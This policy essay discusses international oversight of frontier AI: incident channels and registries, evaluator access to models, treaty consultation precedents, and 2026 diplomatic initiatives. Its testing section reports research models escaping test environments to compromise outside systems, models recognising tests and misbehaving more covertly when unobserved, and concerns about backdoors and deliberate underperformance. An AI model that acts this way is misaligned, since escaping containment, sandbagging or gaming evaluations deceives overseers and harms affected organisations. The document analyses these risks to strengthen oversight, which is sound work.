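Specialists who spoke to Voice of America, the US-funded broadcaster, disagreed about where to set the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also mentions an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal, which might meet neither test because the victim was in a third country.

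Triolo added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Without these steps, officials using the line may know less about an incident than the press has already reported.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He described the alert channel as something they had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China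 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Without a written text, the promise is hard to interpret and even harder to check.

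Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue's first round in the United States in September, and the two governments confirmed a second for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report. The channel was apparently still a plan in mid-November, and none of the reports named here describes an alert passing through it.

### A register of incidents

A bilateral channel excludes other countries and the public. In an open letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first and argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists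 call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story.

Running the registry is an informational power. The containment standards go further if states must enforce them, because a developer that must disconnect its computers loses some control over how it trains and tests a model. A government could reasonably accept the registry but refuse the standards.

The scientists said that the registry should "eventually" be public. The delay makes sense because an incident report can describe a weakness that the company hasn't yet repaired, and publishing it immediately would help the next attacker. A workable system might give the body a confidential report within days and the public a summary some months later. The treaty would need to set a deadline for the public summary, because companies would otherwise keep finding reasons to delay it.

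Even an honestly run registry can mislead if developers in some countries report a smaller share of their incidents than others. Suppose developers in one country have ten serious incidents and report eight, while those in another have forty and report four. The first country looks twice as dangerous, though it had a quarter of the incidents. Its developers may then conclude that reporting openly puts them at a disadvantage. Mandatory reporting, with national penalties for concealment, reduces this problem. So do reports from victims, who have less reason to keep quiet than the company whose model broke into their systems.

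Secrecy is a harder problem to solve. From a run's planned FLOP and start date, competitors can estimate when a stronger model will appear and how much its developer has spent. A rival government may also be able to infer military plans. The body can publish broad ranges, but its staff, some of whom will come from rival states, still need the exact figures. Triolo thought the durability of the American-Chinese channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Companies may also share only the data that flatters them, a risk Pouget and colleagues raised about using industry sources.

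### Declarations that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how voluntary declarations work over decades. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and they later added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. They treat this as a political commitment, and a state that sends nothing faces no penalty. Fewer than half of the members took part for most of the scheme's history, and about half of the more than 180 members did in the early 2020s.

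Laziness and a shortage of staff probably explain many of the gaps, since most of these countries have little to declare. The worse failure was that the Soviet Union sent declarations while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. The other members had no right to visit a suspicious laboratory to check whether the declarations were accurate.

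Few countries host frontier training runs, so a participation rate of 50% could be adequate for an AI body, but only if it included the United States and China. Large data centres are also much easier to spot than laboratories that grow bacteria. But an outsider who finds a data centre can't tell from its chips whether they are training a new model or serving customers of an old one, so a false declaration could go undetected.

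### Shared facts as a condition of stronger powers

Supporters of a modest mandate answer that stronger ones depend on it. Pouget and colleagues write that shared scientific understanding has been a "necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, although it doesn't guarantee cooperation. A body also can't license runs it doesn't know about, or choose a sensible compute threshold without knowing how many runs would cross it. A few years of advance notices would provide this information and show which states report honestly while the stakes are fairly low.

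The practical version is more convincing than the scientific one, for which "necessary" is probably too strong. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, while researchers were still establishing what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. If states had to agree fully on the risks of AI before restraining anyone, they would probably act too late, given the panel's own warning about late evidence.

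Declarations do not automatically lead to inspections. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention had been exchanging declarations for 14 years when, in 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added visits to laboratories, and the negotiations collapsed. States that want an informational body to gain stronger powers later would benefit from setting a date in its mandate for deciding on them. Under Resolution 79/325, the General Assembly "may" decide on the future of the panel and the Dialogue during the session that begins in September 2027, but it is not required to.

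## Powers to test models during and after training

If developers only have a duty to report, an international body must rely on what they declare. With a power to test, the body can find out for itself whether a model can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. The quality of the tests depends on how much access testers have to the model, and so far companies and the governments that host them have decided how much access anyone gets.

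### What exists at each stage

Before a training run starts, there is no model to test, so the developer can supply only a plan, a forecast of the model's abilities and perhaps a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a project is safe enough to go ahead). Developers make forecasts partly by training small models with the same methods and extrapolating from the results. This method predicts fairly well how accurately a large model will continue ordinary text, but it works much less well for a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network, which may improve abruptly or depend on later rounds of training.

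A body that has to approve a training run in advance can ask whether the company's earlier forecasts came true. It can also make its approval conditional on tests at fixed points in the run. If it approves the run unconditionally on the first day, that approval stands even if a test two months later gives a worrying result.

During a training run, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints among the things a company could show to outside evaluators. Checkpoints from pre-training are awkward to test because they continue text instead of following instructions. A tester who asks one for a hacking program may get nonsense even if the model has most of the necessary knowledge, so a fair test needs some post-training first.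 Checkpoints from the later reinforcement learning stage behave more like the finished product.

Testing also takes time, and training may continue in the meantime. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Suppose testers receive a checkpoint on day 30 of the imagined 90-day run, after $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and take the full four weeks. If training continues, the model will have been trained with about $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the time they report, nearly twice as much as the version they tested. If the developer has to pause training instead, two such tests add 56 days to the run.

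Companies have often allowed much less time than the Code suggests. Charnock and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI deception, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

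Testers can examine the model that people will use, with its tools and safeguards, only after training, and the developer may still alter it before release. Some dangers arise before release. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what had happened. A mandate that begins only when a company is ready to sell its model would miss such events.

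### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model itself into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators question a model and read its output, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the system. The table uses slightly finer divisions and adds access to staff and records.

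| Access | What an evaluator can conclude | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What ordinary users can get from the product. Refusals may hide what the model is able to do. | Very little, since anyone can use it |
| Versions without safeguards | Roughly what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards | An evaluator could use the model for an attack |
| Internal reasoning | Whether a poor result reflects inability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance | Competitors could train their own models on the reasoning |
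| Internal states and weights | Whether the model has hidden abilities or behaviours that questions fail to bring out | Someone could reconstruct the design or steal the model |
| Staff and records | What the training data may have taught, and whether the company's own tests support its claims | Trade secrets and weaknesses in the safeguards could leak |

A simple calculation shows why access to a model's internal workings is valuable. Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent trials and the model never does anything dangerous. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

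$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model can pass a thousand trials without failing and still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If customers give it a million similar tasks, it could fail about 3,000 times. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The tester can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they have already thought of that answer.

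More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, to be very hard to find through questions alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Evaluators may also have to rely on what a company tells them. OpenAI gave METR, a research group that tests frontier models, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

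Companies are cautious about giving evaluators access to their models because someone who can see token probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might recover some of its weights. People who test models for several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, logging what they do, or having them work on site.

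Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that testing arrangements must protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, because a test loses its value once the developer knows the questions. Yet an evaluator who works through the developer's servers may be showing it every question. The American government's testing centre faces the same difficulty. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre's partner, Scale AI, wrote DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, and withheld it from developers because models adapt to widely available tests.

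Testing models would be harder for an international body than it is for a national agency, because some of the body's staff would come from rival states. The body would also need to know that the model it was testing came from the declared training run, which requires checking the hardware as well as the model.

### How much a result is worth

Even an evaluator with excellent access can misread the results. Test questions and their answers end up in training data, as Manheim describes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, and developers aim for better scores on tests they know. Scores can also be hard to interpret. On DualChem, the best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, but a regulator can't tell from that number alone whether any of the models would enable a novice to make a poison. Many models also recognised that a question might serve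 a harmful purpose and answered it anyway, which is arguably more informative than the score.

The problem is worse for AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026) that many existing methods suit agents badly. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel of Stanford University explains that results become less predictable as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the exact test setting.

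Another difficulty is that models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. Removing passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

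Newer models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model put this awareness into words in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to receive at least the model's unedited reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to retrain the model, and its activations (the internal values it computes while producing an answer). If the company's own staff use a deeper method, Apollo wants evaluators to get an equivalent unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. One such method is steering, in which researchers suppress the internal pattern associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic did this with Mythos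 Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

Apollo Research tests models for all the leading developers, so it has an interest in deeper access, but the developers' own experiments support its case. It is less clear how well the remedies work. Steering may disturb more than the pattern it targets, so the extra misbehaviour could partly be a side effect. An evaluator could also misinterpret the activations.

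Most of these weaknesses make a model look safer than it is. An evaluator who is rushed, or whom the model has recognised, is more likely to miss a real danger than to report a false one, though both happen. A dangerous result therefore deserves more confidence than a reassuring one. A treaty rule that halts training after a dangerous result can work with imperfect tests, but certifying a model as safe requires much better ones.

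### The International Network

Ten governments already cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has the second-most AI computing power, is not a member.

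The Network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding document is the Seoul Statement of Intent of May 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, and its experts first met that November. Because the statement is not a treaty, it gives the Network no legal power over its members or companies. The members adopted the present name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", and the members now describe their work as the science of measurement.

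Their joint tests are mainly experiments in testing methods. An early exercise in ten languages found that safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and that automatic graders didn't always agree with human ones. The third exercise, on agents, was meant to develop common methods. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain the part on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. No company needed the members' approval to release a product.

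In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice guidance for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, keep settings comparable, get the best performance out of a model and record what happened. This is useful groundwork for any treaty, because if British and Japanese testers get different results from the same model, governments need to know whether the model behaved differently or was tested differently.

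The Network can't make a company hand over a model, and its members mostly rely on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test models before and after release, but Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the newer American scheme for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient about a company's current model if it needs the company's goodwill to test the next one.

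### The Paris Call

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a French-led declaration of 9 November 2026, would give the Network's methods a larger role. In it, policymakers, researchers and developers commit to "establishing a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". Common technical standards and testing tools would support the framework, which doesn't exist yet.

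The signatories intend to draw on the Network's work and focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to test their models, and set up ways to shut the models down.

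Excluding "sensitive" results could undermine the repository. A government would keep secret a result showing that a model can help make a biological weapon, but it could safely publish one showing that the model can't. The published results may then look more reassuring than the full evidence. The repository could at least record that a test took place and that its result was withheld.

Six countries signed at the start: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the ten companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups and research bodies also joined, including SaferAI and LawZero. The declaration remains open to others, but public reports up to early December name no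 later signatories.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Treasury Secretary Bessent still took part in the meeting. Britain and Japan, which run two of the more active testing institutes, also took part but are not on the initial list of signatories.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the text contains no shared risk limits. The French presidency's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The missing limits are probably the more serious gap for anyone hoping to base a mandate on the declaration, because two governments could run identical tests, agree that a model can carry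 out a serious cyberattack, and still disagree about whether its developer should stop.

### The host state's control over access

Britain's experience in the autumn of 2026 shows that a testing agency can do little if the developer's government objects. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded public body of its kind and had long-standing arrangements to test American models before release.

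On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

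Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, sources told Politico. The request covered models that the companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported on 25 September that the administration wanted to make sure American models were secure before it let partners see them, and that a British official had confirmed the account. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

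It is unclear whether the same policy explains the earlier refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the White House request. But ITPro treats the two as separate events, and the reported request concerned models that came out three weeks later.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the short-lived block, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day. When a journalist asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

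In June, the week before AI executives met leaders at the G7 summit in France, the US administration issued a directive preventing foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models, according to SecurityWeek. The directive went further than the September request for early access for a testing agency, because it affected foreign users in general.

The American security argument has some merit, since each extra organisation with early access adds to the risk that a model leaks. But if a close ally with an expert agency needed ministerial lobbying to regain access, a worldwide body with Chinese staff could hardly rely on informal cooperation. Its treaty would have to oblige the host state to allow testing. The host could keep the right to examine a model first, but the treaty would need to set a deadline so that the security review could not last until the model was on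 sale. A large market such as the EU could also make testing a condition of sale, though this would not cover a model that a company trains only for its own use or for its government.

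## Powers to be notified and consulted before a run

Even thorough testing reveals little about a training run that hasn't begun. A consultative mandate involves the body earlier by requiring the government to give notice, wait, and answer the body's opinion, which it may reject. Treaties on Antarctica, nuclear power and shared rivers have required much the same for decades, so there is a record of how governments respond to advice they dislike.

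### From notice to publication

The procedure begins with a rule about which runs it covers. A compute threshold is the obvious choice, but post-training makes it harder to apply. If a developer ran six large rounds of reinforcement learning in a year, and each needed its own 60-day wait that couldn't overlap with the others, it would spend 360 days waiting. A workable rule would let the developer notify the body of a year's planned runs at once, and again only if it changed the plan substantially.

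The notice has to be detailed enough for an expert to challenge. The site, dates and planned FLOP are easy to provide. The body also needs the developer's forecast of the model's abilities, its plans for protecting the weights, and its schedule for testing checkpoints.

During the standstill, the body's experts write their opinion. If they miss the deadline, the run should be allowed to start. Otherwise staff could block a run by delaying, a power the states never granted them. The government then replies in writing, with reasons. Publication comes last, but it must happen before the run begins so that outsiders have time to react.

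### Antarctic evaluations

Annex I to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1991, is the closest match in form. A state planning an activity with more than a "minor or transitory" impact, such as a new research station, must draft a Comprehensive Environmental Evaluation. The draft must discuss alternatives, including not going ahead, and identify gaps in knowledge. The state must publish the draft, give the other parties 90 days to comment, and send it to the treaty's environmental committee at least 120 days before the next meeting of the treaty's decision-making members.

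The state may not make its final decision until that meeting has had a chance to consider the draft, but this rule can't delay the decision by more than 15 months. The members normally meet once a year, so without the cap, a state that circulated its draft 119 days before one meeting would wait about 16 months for the next. The state must respond to the comments in its final evaluation and circulate it at least 60 days before work starts.

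For AI, 15 months is far too long, and a body would need standing experts instead of an annual meeting. The Antarctic trigger is also weak because each state judges for itself whether its project will have more than a minor impact. Only a few dozen projects have reached the highest level of assessment.

The best-known case is Russia's drilling into Lake Vostok, which is sealed under nearly four kilometres of ice. Drillers had stopped in 1998, a little over 100 metres above the water, amid fears that the kerosene in the borehole would contaminate it. When the environmental committee considered Russia's draft evaluation in 2003, it wanted much more information. Russia later circulated a final version and broke through to the lake in February 2012. Alan Hemmings and Lorne Kriwoken reviewed the use of these evaluations in 2010 and found little sign that the process had stopped or greatly altered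 any project.

Australia dropped a plan for a paved runway near its Davis station in 2021, citing cost and likely environmental harm. It was still preparing its environmental assessment, and other governments had not yet given an opinion. Having to write the assessment may have influenced the decision more than the prospect of foreign comments, though the rising cost alone could explain it.

### Nuclear discharges and the Cattenom ruling

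Under Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, the 1957 agreement on civil nuclear energy in Europe, a member state must send the European Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste. The data must be enough to show whether the plan could contaminate another member's water, soil or air. The Commission consults experts and gives its opinion within six months. The article doesn't oblige the state to follow or answer the opinion.

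In February 1986, French ministers authorised radioactive discharges from Cattenom, a nuclear power station on the Moselle close to Germany and Luxembourg. They sent the data on the discharges to the Commission only afterwards. The German state of Saarland and others challenged the authorisation. In *Saarland v Minister for Industry* (1988), the European Court of Justice held that the data must reach the Commission before the member state authorises the discharges, while the Commission's opinion can still influence the decision.

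Notice of an AI training run should likewise arrive before the government approves the run. Ideally it would also arrive before the developer signs its main contracts for chips and electricity, because a developer that has committed a billion dollars will resist any advice to wait.

The ruling did not close Cattenom, which was still operating decades later. The Commission's published opinions almost always conclude that a plan is not liable to cause significant contamination in another member state. The plans may have been sound, or operators may have designed them to pass. Either way, the opinions alone can't show how a government would respond to a firm objection.

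Euratom also has a stronger clause, Article 34, for "particularly dangerous experiments". A state must obtain the Commission's opinion on extra safety measures and, if the experiment could affect another member's territory, the Commission's assent. An AI treaty could copy this by requiring the international body's opinion on ordinary large runs and its consent for runs that developers expect to produce a listed dangerous ability. The rule's effect would depend largely on who classifies the run. In 1995, for example, the Commission concluded that French nuclear tests in the Pacific did not fall under Article 34.

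### Neighbours and shared rivers

The Espoo Convention of 1991, a mainly European treaty on cross-border environmental assessment, relies on neighbouring states instead of a central body. A state planning a listed project, such as a refinery or a nuclear power station, must notify any member state it could significantly harm no later than it informs its own public. It then consults that neighbour, takes "due account" of the comments and sends the neighbour its final decision with reasons.

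If the two states disagree about whether the project needs a notice, the neighbour can take the question to an independent inquiry commission. Romania did so over Ukraine's Bystroe shipping canal in the Danube delta. The commission concluded in 2006 that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The convention's members issued Ukraine a formal caution in 2008, but Ukraine kept the canal open. A right to challenge a missing notice would still be valuable for AI, because a developer might split one large run into several that each fall below the threshold.

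Argentina and Uruguay agreed in 1975 on a stricter procedure for works on the river between them. A joint commission makes a preliminary check within 30 days. If it suspects significant damage, the other state has 180 days to respond, and an objection leads to up to another 180 days of negotiations. Uruguay authorised two pulp mills near Fray Bentos without completing these steps, and Argentina sued.

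In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken the procedure, which bars a state from authorising or building the works until it is complete. The Court found no breach of Uruguay's duties to prevent pollution. It treated the finding of a procedural breach as a sufficient remedy and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the one mill that had been built, which had been running since 2007. It also held that once the negotiating period was over, the agreement did not stop Uruguay from building while the case was in court.

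The other project's owner, the Spanish company ENCE, moved it to a different site in 2006. Argentine protesters had blocked bridges to Uruguay by then, and the protests probably influenced the move more than the formal procedure did.

The judgment reveals two gaps that drafters of an AI mandate could fill by extending the standstill while a court considers an urgent complaint and by specifying what a state must do if it lets a run start early. An order to pause the run and repeat the consultation would be much more useful than a declaration two years later that the state was at fault.

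### An imagined run in 2028

Suppose a company plans the run of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for the spring of 2028, under a treaty with a 60-day standstill.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company files its notice, and the state forwards it to the body the same day |
| 11 March | Last day for the body to request missing facts |
| 15 April | The body sends its opinion to the government |
| 30 April | The government replies, the body publishes both texts, and the standstill ends |
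| 1 May | The run starts |
| 15 June | The company completes a security upgrade that the government promised in its reply |
| 30 July | The run ends |

In its opinion, the body advises the company to wait until it can protect the weights against a foreign intelligence service. The government refuses, replying that the early checkpoints won't be worth stealing and that the company will finish the upgrade by 15 June, when the run is half done. The body has obtained a public promise with a date, though it has not delayed the run beyond the standstill. Other governments and the company's customers can see if the company misses that date.

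The wait costs the developer money even if the body has no objection. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the twenty thousand chips cost $960,000 a day. Leaving them idle for sixty days would cost $57.6 million, compared with $86.4 million for the run itself. But the developer would probably use them to serve customers or run small experiments, and if it recovered 80% of their value that way, it would lose about $11.5 million. If it also filed its notice 45 days before it was ready to train, the delay would fall to 15 days and the loss to about $2.9 million. The drawback of filing early is that the body comments on a plan the developer may still change.

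The developer probably worries more about losing ground to rivals. If it is three months ahead of a foreign competitor, it loses two-thirds of its lead over the full 60 days when the competitor doesn't have to wait, but none when both wait equally long. The standstill is about as long as the 60- to 90-day pause proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and raises the same worry about competitors that aren't bound by it.

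### What secrecy permits

States have usually protected their secrets when they agreed to consult. The Espoo Convention does not override their laws on commercial secrecy and national security. Britain withheld data from the European Commission on waste from Jason, a small reactor it was dismantling at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The Commission sued under the Euratom Treaty, and in 2005 the European Court of Justice sided with Britain because the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy.

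An equivalent gap for AI would be much larger, because a company could train a model under a defence contract and sell a version to the public six months later, whereas a reactor in a naval college doesn't later go on sale. A treaty could limit this by requiring full notice before the model moves to civilian use. It could also require a state to declare each time it invokes the exemption, without having to say why. If one country declared no exemptions and another declared eleven in a year, the other members would at least know which country to question.

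Commercial secrets are easier to handle because the body could publish broad ranges instead of exact figures, as it could under a reporting duty. The public version of the opinion would still need enough detail for readers to judge whether the government had answered it.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Governments have so far asked for less strict measures than this. On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal at UN headquarters, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

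They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The power to convene states is the part closest to consultation, but it takes effect only after training has begun, because testing whether a developer has crossed a capability threshold requires a model or at least a checkpoint. The signatories do not ask for notice before training or say whether a run would pause while states met. A treaty could require consultation before any run above a set level of planned FLOP, and a second consultation during the run if a test result is dangerous. The second would require a short pause in training,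 or the model might improve considerably before states met.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests he had inspections in mind as well as meetings. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the leaders did not explicitly ask for a slowdown in AI development.

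The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch, Hindustan Times reported. The United States and China dominate large-scale computing, and President Trump had called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" the week before, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). France later launched the Paris Call, which the Élysée said built on earlier efforts, including the Finnish and Norwegian one.

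By late November, 32 states and the Commission supported the appeal, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, whom the news aggregator Head Topics cites in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Support had grown quickly, but a consultation duty achieves little unless it covers the states where developers carry out the runs.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General Guterres asked there for a risk management framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In his closing remarks he asked states only to "begin discussions" on one. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's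 *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A duty to give notice of large training runs could fit under the transparency requirements, but he did not ask for one.

Both versions were his requests, and the states at the summit agreed to neither. The organisers had not planned to negotiate a common text. According to the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung, the closing statement is the hosts' own political appeal and contains no firm financial pledges. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The statement urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley also said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human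 control.

Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be a structure for countries to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also wanted to avoid a one-size-fits-all model, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the one-year deadline. He intends to recommend that his successor pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a report by the Romanian agency Mediafax.

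During the preparations, Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. If the body consulted members only by circulating notices and waiting for comments, as the Antarctic parties do, many governments would have nobody able to understand the notices, so the body would need its own experts to write the opinion.

### Delay without prevention

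The usual objection is that consultation delays a dangerous project without preventing it, and the precedents mostly support this. International opinions did not stop four governments that were determined to go ahead. Russia reached Lake Vostok, France ran Cattenom, Ukraine kept its canal and Uruguay kept the mill at Fray Bentos.

Supporters of consultation reply that a government has to give its reasons in public, which makes good advice harder to ignore. They can also argue that the famous cases are a biased sample, because a developer that fixes a weakness before filing its notice never becomes a case. This is plausible, and Australia's runway may be an example, but such effects are very hard to measure.

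How much a government loses by ignoring the advice depends on who reads its reply and what they can do about it. Suppose following the advice would cost a country $50 million in delay, while ignoring it might lead foreign customers to cancel contracts worth $300 million. If the chance of cancellation is 10%, the expected loss is $30 million and the government ignores the advice. At 20%, the expected loss is $60 million, so following the advice is cheaper.

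Some politicians want to raise that probability. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets, allAfrica reported. Mottley agreed that an AI developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. A published warning that the developer had ignored would be useful evidence in a claim for compensation.

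National courts could also help enforce a duty to notify. EU members must notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and then wait at least three months before adopting them. In *CIA Security* (1996) and *Unilever Italia* (2000), the European Court of Justice held that national courts must refuse to apply rules that a government failed to notify or adopted during the waiting period. An AI treaty could similarly require members to treat a training permit as void if the government issued it before the waiting period ended. A judge could enforce that rule without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

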